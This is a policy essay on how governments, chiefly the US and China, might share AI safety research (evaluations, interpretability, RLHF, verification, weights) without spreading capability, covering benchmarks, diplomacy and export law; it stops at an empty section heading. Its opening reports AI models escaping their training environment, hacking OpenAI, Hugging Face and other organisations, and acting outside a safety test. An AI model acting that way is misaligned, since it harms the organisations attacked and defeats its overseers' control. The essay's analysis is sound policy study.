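# Sharing AI safety research between countries without spreading dangerous capability

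## What goes into a frontier AI model and what countries might share

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. The models' abilities can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank's engineers can also find it for a thief. Harm also crosses borders easily. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund, describes how a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has since acted outside the limits of a safety test.

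Governments therefore have reason to pool what they know about testing, understanding and controlling models. But much of this knowledge is closely related to knowledge of how to build a powerful model or misuse one. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capability to actors who lacked it. Even a well-meaning government can cause it by giving a partner more than the partner needs or by sending a secret somewhere it is easier to steal. The danger depends on what is shared, and "AI safety research" is too broad a category for judging it, so the parts of making a model have to be considered separately.

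### From chips to a deployed model

Suppose a company sets out to train a language model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model responds to its input. It needs compute, a word that covers both the chips and data centres on which companies train and run models and the amount of calculation those chips perform. A common rule of thumb for the amount is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

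where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With 20 trillion tokens, the invented model needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ such operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run, so 50,000 of these chips would be busy for about ten weeks. Many real models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the bill.

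Training starts from random parameters. The model receives some text and predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model with a broad command of language, code and facts. The company's engineers decide which text to keep and in what proportions, how to arrange the model's internal layers, how large each adjustment should be, and what to do when a run goes wrong after several weeks. These decisions are part of the training recipe, which is the knowledge needed to train a model, including its architecture, data selection, settings, training stages and code.

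Training produces a set of weights, the numbers the model has learned, which are also commonly called parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. At two bytes per number, the invented model's weights take up two terabytes and fit on a single hard drive.

The model is not yet ready for customers, so in later stages of training engineers show it examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic or human grader rewards the better attempts. These stages include alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make a model pursue the aims they intend. Alignment methods are hard to separate from the rest of training because the procedure that teaches a model to refuse a request for a weapon design can also teach it to write better programs. When safety work makes a model more capable in general as a side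 effect, researchers call this a capability externality. Developers also add safeguards around the finished model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers record the numbers that pass between the model's layers while it handles a prompt, and try to work out what those numbers represent. They need the model's weights to do this, or at least a connection that lets them see more than its answers.

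Before releasing a model, the company runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. A model may refuse a plain question or answer it less well than it could, so testers use elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or extra training to bring out the model's best performance. If the elicitation is weak, a dangerous model can look harmless.

The company then deploys the model. It may keep the weights on its own servers and sell the model's answers, or it may publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Structured access is a middle option, in which outsiders use or study a model under set limits without receiving its weights. Even if the weights stay on the company's servers, a competitor can copy some of the model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. This practice has already caused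 a diplomatic dispute. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. China rejected the accusation as groundless.

Verification methods are separate from this sequence and let one party check another's claims about its chips, training runs or models. For example, a party might check that a data centre ran no training job above an agreed size, or that the model a company tested is the one it released.

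### How the components differ as goods

Compute is the most familiar kind of good, because an hour of chip time used by one user cannot go to another, and the owner can count the hours, bill for them and stop them. A government can share compute with a partner by selling chips, which are hard to get back, or by renting out time on chips at home, which it can end quickly. US policy towards China now restricts both. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and the Commerce Department had just tightened the rules for overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

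Weights, by contrast, can be copied for almost nothing, and a copy leaves the original in place and cannot be recalled. The two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit a second. The thief would not need the 50,000 chips either, because sixteen H200s have enough memory to hold one working copy. Most of the cost of a frontier model goes into producing the weights, so a thief who copies them gets the product of all that spending at once.

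A training recipe consists partly of code and settings stored in files and partly of engineers' experience. An engineer remembers which of a hundred attempts failed and why, and can take that knowledge to a new employer in another country without copying any files. Nobody can measure how much spreads this way, and a single casual remark that a certain approach does work might save a competitor months. But a recipe's value depends on how much compute the recipient has, because they still have to train the model. This is much less true of weights.

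Evaluations include results, test questions and elicitation techniques, which carry very different risks. A result may be a single sentence saying that the model could not complete the attack. Sharing it gives away little, although the partner has no way of knowing whether it is true. Sharing the questions is riskier because a good set of questions about making a pathogen is partly a guide to making one, and elicitation techniques can show a stranger how to get the most out of a model. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Singer (2026) proposes that the United States and China discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He would have both countries withhold the prompts they use to make models disclose sensitive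 data, and the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. He also wants AI companies to help prepare the talks, since diplomats may not realise when they are about to reveal a trade secret.

Researchers share interpretability and alignment methods mostly as papers and code. A partner can apply these methods to its own models, so neither side has to show the other its model weights. This no longer holds if the two sides want to study the same frontier model together.

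Verification methods are unusual because a country that has them benefits when a rival has them too. A country is unlikely to let inspectors use a measuring device that it cannot examine, and the inspecting country probably will not trust the device's readings unless it can reproduce them.

### Allies, rivals and the public

Anything a government shares goes to allies, rivals or the public. Allies are the natural recipients of sensitive material because they can sign secrecy agreements and face consequences for breaking them, but a secret held in five countries is only as safe as it is in the country that guards it least well. A rival will use whatever it receives to its own advantage, so the government has to consider what the rival already has. In AI safety, a rival sometimes has nearly the same knowledge. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed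 its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called its results similar to his company's. Material released to the public can't be taken back, and it reaches people who aren't bound by treaties or deterred by threats of retaliation.

How these audiences rank from safe to dangerous depends on what is shared. A trick for getting a model to explain how to culture a pathogen might help a lone attacker a great deal, but it adds little to a rival state, which has its own biologists. A more efficient training recipe is very useful to the rival state and of little use to the attacker, who has no data centre.

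The parties also choose how closely to work. In coordination, each side tests its own models, and the two agree on methods, compare conclusions or warn each other of trouble. In collaboration, they work jointly, sharing staff, a facility or a model. Collaboration exposes more, chiefly because people who solve problems together learn each other's recipes even if no one means to teach them. Proposed joint international AI projects would have this problem, while an exchange of warnings mostly avoids it.

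Some governments, mainly allies, already have ways to work together on AI safety. Several countries have founded public institutes that test advanced models, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In November 2024 such bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have run joint tests of models, and in December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member, so the United States and China, which have the strongest models, have had to talk elsewhere.

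### What the United States and China have agreed

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Singer says the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer thinks the United States was right to refuse to trade chips for safety promises and should refuse again.

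The subject came up again when President Trump visited President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

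Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. As it closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement. Instead, each government issued a statement of a few sentences, which ChinaTechNews.com reprinted together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both statements set up a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November. The American statement calls this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese one calls it an AI dialogue. The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

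These texts commit the governments to exchange views and to have a means of sending warnings. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has come closer to naming a component for exchange, though this is one American official's expectation.

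Much is missing even from the modest part. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements do not specify who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He sees an advantage in a mechanism that requires only shared vulnerability, not prior trust. But the record of earlier lines is discouraging. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The companies also have no part in the arrangement, although they would usually be the first to know that a model had escaped. The September texts contain no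 promise to share weights, recipes, compute, interpretability or verification methods.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments' accounts of the meeting only partly overlap. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that involves AI, but the Chinese account does not mention this. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of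 military AI*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions the AI dialogue session due that month. The two leaders are to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

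## How to judge whether sharing something spreads capability

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not named a component they would exchange. To choose one, they would have to work out what a partner could do with it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to sort safety research in this way.

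### Four risks of sharing

Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety work may advance the global frontier, making the best models more capable, including in dangerous ways. It may also help a rival catch up. It may expose sensitive information about things other than AI. For example, a joint study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure would need details of that infrastructure. Finally, it may give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

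Advancing the frontier of AI capability is different from helping a rival catch up. If two rivals invent a better training method together and both adopt it, the frontier advances but the gap between them stays the same. The gap narrows without any advance in the frontier when the leader shares a method it has already used for a year. A government worried about the frontier has a reason not to do the research at all, even alone, while one worried about its lead can do the research and keep the results secret.

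The researchers graded four areas of work against these risks. They use "protocols" to mean written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and "infrastructure" to mean shared computers and research software.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
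| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Sharing protocols is least likely to spread dangerous capability because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification is nearly as safe, since the parties can agree in advance which claims to check, and checking a claim about a model does not usually improve the model. Sharing evaluations can give the partner elicitation techniques and specialist knowledge of weapons. Infrastructure can be used for almost anything, so a chip cluster built for safety experiments could also be used to train a model for attacking networks.

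These grades are expert judgements, and nobody measured how much capability a partner gained from work in any of the four areas. The scale is also coarse. No area scores above moderate, and a single grade for evaluations covers both a test for biased answers and a test for help with nerve agents. The ranking leaves out the benefits of cooperation. It also has no rows for interpretability, alignment methods, training recipes or weights, which account for much of the difficulty.

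Talks can also reveal how advanced a country's AI is. Guest and Williams's *Topics for track IIs* (2024), a guide to unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, points out that when a developer mentions a new test for a dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that its models are close to having that ability. They don't learn any technique from this, but they may learn where to spend money or which weakness to attack.

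### Safety methods that make models more useful

Safety research can spread capability in large part because of capability externalities, where work meant to make models safer also makes them more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use both to make models helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests.

In RLHF, people look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers collect many of these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

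P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. The engineers then adjust the language model so its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

RLHF can train a model towards whatever its human raters prefer. It can teach a model to refuse requests or to program better, and an army could hire raters who favour good attack plans. Guest and Williams therefore expect that sharing insights about RLHF would lower a rival's risk of accidents but also help it build more useful systems, including offensive ones.

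Some safety research can increase a model's underlying ability as well as its obedience. Guest and Williams note that interpretability work done for safety seems to have contributed to methods that let models handle longer texts. They think other topics carry little of this risk, including keeping AI systems safe when they interact, making models averse to acquiring power, and detecting anomalies such as an input unlike anything in the training data. An anomaly detector raises an alarm without making the model more capable, and a power-averse model might even be worse at some tasks. This reasoning is plausible, but similarly plausible reasoning about which safety work is separate from capability has often been wrong.

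### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability

That record comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, who use the word to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. They asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that wouldn't improve anyway as models get bigger.

"Safetywashing" collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, among other things. It put the benchmarks on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. If B is the table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and w is the list of weights, the models' capability scores are B × w. This single number per model captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the table.

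They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability was hardly measuring anything else. The researchers counted correlations below 0.4 as low.

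| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
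| Resisting human-written prompts that get round refusals | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. People prefer cleverer answers, so a benchmark that rewards the answers people prefer also favors more capable models. On other benchmarks, more capable models scored worse because they agreed with users more and knew more that would help someone make a weapon.

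The choice of metric could change a result greatly. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards the model for being right. A measure that isolated the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. Verbal arguments were little help in predicting such differences. The case for studying typos and reworded sentences that confuse a model sounds much like the case for studying prompts that get round its refusals. Yet a leading benchmark for typos and rewording had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, while the newer benchmarks for prompts that get round refusals all had negative correlations. This counts against any ranking that rests on argument alone, including the grades from Bucknall and colleagues.

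Still, these correlations are not enough to decide whether to share a method. They show that more capable models tend to do better on TruthfulQA, for example, but a government needs to know whether a method that raises a model's TruthfulQA score also makes that model more capable. To find out, a developer has to apply the method to one model and measure its TruthfulQA score and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues also tested models that are now far behind the frontier, and they left out interpretability and anomaly detection, which had no well-established benchmarks, so their data do not cover some of the topics that look safest to share.

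Later work supports the warning about metrics but shows a less consistent overall pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Models with more general knowledge did better on a measure that covered both safe and unsafe records (0.71), but hardly better at recognising the safe ones (0.16). A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's headline score.

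In the same study, capability correlated with success at ordinary tasks (0.60) but had no consistent relation to safety. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but this disappeared across 18. A government that judges a method on a handful of models may therefore mistake chance for a real effect. Encouragingly, models from different companies with similar capability scores differed in safety. This fits the idea that some safety know-how is distinct from capability, though it does not prove that the safer companies know something the others don't.

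Some evidence suggests that safety gets worse as models improve. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and finds preliminary reports that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) observes that one could judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. A percentage gain in safety therefore means little unless we know which harm it refers to and who is using the model.

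### When 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable is a good bargain

Sheehan's rule of thumb in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) is that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a method that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Sheehan doesn't give units for these percentages, so anyone using the example has to invent them.

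Suppose a rival's model causes 400 serious accidents a year and the method prevents a quarter of them. Suppose too that the gain in capability leads people to use the model 2 per cent more and makes each accident 2 per cent worse. Total harm still falls by 22 per cent (0.75 × 1.02 × 1.02 = 0.78). The extra capability would have to raise harm by a third to cancel the benefit, so on these numbers Sheehan is right by a wide margin.

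The same percentages bring much less benefit if the rival's model causes few accidents to begin with. If it causes only four a year, the method prevents one of them, and the rival still gains 2 per cent in capability.

The 2 per cent improvement can also matter far more than it sounds. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time has practically no chance of finishing, and raising that rate to 81.6 per cent makes no practical difference. But a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time finishes the attack in about 5 per cent of attempts. A 2 per cent improvement, to 98.9 per cent per step, lets it finish in about 34 per cent, seven times as often. Even if the new safeguard stopped a quarter of those successes, 26 per cent of attempts would still get through. Real agents can retry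 failed steps, which changes the per-step success rate at which the jump occurs but does not remove the jump. When an ability lies just below a danger threshold, a small general improvement may be the worst thing to share.

The partner may also keep the gain and drop the safeguard. In the accident example, harm then rises to 1.04 times its old level. Sharing would still reduce expected harm as long as the partner had more than about a 16 per cent chance of keeping the safeguard. That threshold is low, but it is based only on accidents. A state that removes a safeguard on purpose probably wants the model for something the safeguard would have blocked. So it matters whether the partner can keep the gain without the safeguard. A partner that removes a filter for dangerous requests has gained nothing from it, but a partner that learns a better form of RLHF can keep the whole technique and change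 what it rewards.

Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can be hard to distinguish from building it. If a direct technical exchange looks too risky, the two sides could discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

### What the recipient would have anyway

The effect of sharing is better judged by comparing what a rival has after receiving something with what it would have had on the same date without help. Comparing the rival before and after can overstate the effect. If the rival already has the method, sharing it spreads no capability, but if it would have found the method alone in four months, sharing gives it four months' extra use.

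This counterfactual test explains why Guest and Williams expect discussions of published research to add little to proliferation. Bucknall and colleagues make the same point about research software, since so much already exists that a little more might hardly help. Basic RLHF now passes the test because its outline has been public for years, but an unpublished technique for getting better feedback from people might not.

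Some dangerous abilities soon become widely available. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. They also report that scientists broadly expect hacking ability on the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to spread and cause disruption within months, in some cases through open-weight models with ineffective safeguards. Secrecy that lasts so short a time is less useful than it seems, though a few months may be enough for defenders to repair the most important software.

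The test is easy to abuse because anyone who wants to share something can say that the other side will soon have it, and outsiders can seldom check. Guest and Williams suspect that governments tend to overestimate their rivals' capabilities, because security agencies assume the worst. A government that does this would also underestimate how much it was giving away. The test also lowers the estimated benefit of sharing, because if the rival would have built the same safeguard next month, sharing it prevents only a month of accidents.

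### What withholding costs

A country that keeps a safety method to itself may face a rival with a less safe system. No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it. Even research that one country does alone could make every country's practices safer. Casper and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. They think that competitors can often share much of what their safety researchers learn with little or no loss to themselves, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing will assume the rival has abandoned safety for speed, which can make the race more dangerous.

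A country can weigh the risk of withholding safety research against the risk of sharing it. Suppose a rival's model has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that crosses the border, and a safety method would cut this to 3 per cent. Sharing the method makes the country safer if it raises the yearly chance of an equally bad deliberate attack by less than one percentage point. Guest and Williams allow that the same reasoning could justify sharing even tests for offensive abilities, if a rival were likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to attack. They do not estimate how likely that situation is, and nobody has reliable figures for either risk.

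Sharing safety research can also help a rival deploy AI sooner. Bucknall and colleagues note that a safety advance may make a system fit for deployment, so an army that had held back an unreliable model might start to use it. Some methods are also hard to share without revealing other secrets. The United States could share early permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union partly because they were simple. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing more complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high level of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets as it explains them. A method that can be explained in a short paper is therefore easier to share safely than one that a partner can learn only by working with its inventors.

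## How export law separates open research from controlled technology

Export laws already divide technical knowledge into what anyone may send abroad and what needs a licence. These laws cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies them through the Export Administration Regulations. Many of the items on the US control list come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, not including China, that agree by consensus on what to control and then write the controls into their own laws.

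Export officials work through a fixed series of questions, and the answers depend more on whether something is on a control list or open to the public than on how dangerous it is. Bucknall and colleagues instead grade research by how much capability it would give a partner.

### How the sorting works

An American researcher who wants to send a file to a colleague abroad starts with the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which in export law means information for developing, producing or using something. Anything that falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but has no entry on the list is classed as EAR99, and most of it can go to most countries without a licence. Other agencies control some subjects separately. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export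 Administration Regulations*, the Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear materials, so a test of whether a model can help someone enrich uranium may fall under that department's rules.

An export control list usually covers both an object and the knowledge "required" for it. Wassenaar defines "required" narrowly, as covering only the knowledge peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. If the list covers chips above a certain speed, the circuit design that gets a chip past that speed is required technology, but a general method for cooling servers is not. Knowledge can be required for a listed product even if harmless products also use it. If a government listed models above some level of ability, a training method that lifted a model over that level would probably count as required technology, even if its inventors meant it as safety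 work.

The researcher then checks whether the file is published or comes from fundamental research. The regulations don't cover the file if either is true. Otherwise, the licence requirement depends on the country, the recipient and the intended use. Commerce keeps an Entity List of organisations that can receive very little without a licence, and it treats China as under a US arms embargo. Finally, the researcher looks for a licence exception and applies for a licence if none fits.

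### What counts as open research

Technology or software counts as published once the public can get it with no restrictions on passing it on, for instance from a library, an open conference or a website. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, this includes a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the sender intends to make it public if a journal accepts it.

American export law defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

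The notes to the Wassenaar lists contain similar but narrower exemptions. They cover technology "in the public domain", which means already available without restrictions, and "basic scientific research", which means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a practical goal. Much interpretability research has the practical goal of making models safer. It could therefore fail the Wassenaar test for basic research but pass the American one, which depends on openness, regardless of the work's purpose.

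Britain follows the stricter reading. HEECA's *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022), guidance from the association of export-control staff at British universities, warns that intending to publish a paper does not put it in the public domain. A scientist in London may therefore break the law by emailing a foreign co-author a draft that contains controlled technology, even though the same email might be legal if sent from Boston.

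The American exclusion is also limited and easy to lose. It covers the results of a project but not controlled material that goes into it. The University of Hawaii tells its staff that foreign colleagues may be free to see a study's results while a sponsor's data remain open only to US persons. Researchers lose the exclusion if they give a sponsor a veto over publication, though they can let the sponsor check a draft for its own trade secrets. According to Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, they also lose it if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members. A company that bars Chinese citizens from a joint study as a precaution can therefore bring the whole study under export control.

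Under a less well-known exclusion in American export law, people working on a technical standard that they intend to publish can exchange EAR99 technology and software without falling under the regulations. EAR99 items are those with no specific entry on the Commerce Control List. Most methods for testing models have no entry, so a government drafting a common testing standard with foreign institutes should face few problems.

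### Deemed exports and mixed-nationality teams

Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting a foreign colleague read the code on a screen or explaining it to them in a meeting can be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* states that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

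For a team of four in California, showing everyone the same controlled source code would have these results:

| Team member | How the law treats the release |
|---|---|
| French citizen on a work visa | Export to France |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa, formerly only an Iranian citizen | Export to Canada |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence | No export |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Export to China |

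The rule is little help in deciding whom to trust. It treats the two Chinese citizens differently because of their immigration status, although either could tell someone in China what they had read. It also exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read, so a lab may be able to let the fourth colleague use a tool without showing how it works.

Export controls don't cover open research, so academic AI teams of many nationalities seldom need licences. An AI company's unpublished work isn't exempt. If the US Commerce Department added training recipes to its list of controlled technology, a company would have to check the citizenship or immigration status of everyone present before discussing one.

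### The fight over intrusion software

Security researchers have already been through a dispute much like the one AI safety researchers might face. In December 2013, after reports that companies such as Italy's Hacking Team had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, the Wassenaar states added controls on systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and on the technology for developing it, but not on intrusion software itself. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections in order to extract data or make a program run someone else's instructions.

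The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused trouble for security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to show the software's maker how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation also counts as controlled technology. In May 2015 BIS proposed requiring licences to export the controlled items to every country except Canada. It received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The same year, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest it sponsored in Tokyo because it was unsure how Japan's version of the rule would apply.

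The United States dropped its proposal and went back to Wassenaar, whose members agreed on changes in December 2017. The new text exempts technology shared for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. It also exempts technology shared for cyber incident response, which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The American version took effect in March 2022, along with a licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports. That exception is stricter for government users in countries such as China and Russia.

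The exemption seems to have worked for people who report flaws. The protests died down, and a researcher can now explain an exploit to a foreign software company without worrying about these entries. But the exemption covers only knowledge, not the controlled tools, and the recipient must have some part in repairing the flaw. Two researchers who privately compare ways of breaking into a phone, with no plan to report anything, still need some other legal protection.

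The control was less successful at its original aim. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but bases its controls on the same lists, and its government kept licensing exports of Pegasus, the NSO Group's spyware. The broad control had alarmed many defenders but did little to stop NSO, because the company's own government approved the sales. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List by name.

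A similar exemption could help with AI incidents. The channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up in September 2026 would be of little use if a company needed a licence to explain to a foreign developer how that developer's model had escaped. An exemption with the 2017 wording would cover information sent to whoever can fix the problem, but not the same information exchanged between two safety institutes for research. Most ordinary cooperation would therefore need another legal route.

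### Model weights on and off the list

No entry covered model weights until January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that sending such weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. Commerce would presume approval for 18 allies and partners and refusal for everyone else. An exception let companies headquartered in the allied countries receive weights without a licence, unless the recipient was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on chips under American control.

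The threshold was simple to apply but crude. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model would have needed a licence because its training would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. With a fifth less training data, it would have taken 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and needed no licence, though it might have been almost as capable.

Open-weight models were exempt however much compute went into them. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even above the compute threshold. This second exemption is a legal version of the counterfactual test, since it lifts the control on a model's weights once a rival could download a better model. If open-weight models trail the frontier by as much as Casper and colleagues estimate, many closed models would have become exempt within about a year.

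The exemption for open weights is harder to defend as a safety measure, because it let a company give everyone a model that it could not have sent to one foreign partner. The practical argument for the exemption is that nobody can contain weights after publication, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. That explains why a government would not try to control later copies, but not why the first release should need no approval.

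In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but its text stayed in the regulations. The copy that BIS displayed in April 2026 still had a provision on weights made abroad. A later rule formally removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026 and also tightened controls on Chinese companies' remote use of chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Closed weights now have no entry of their own, even though they are the component that would be most useful to a thief. They presumably fall into EAR99 unless some other entry covers them.

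### When access to a model became an export

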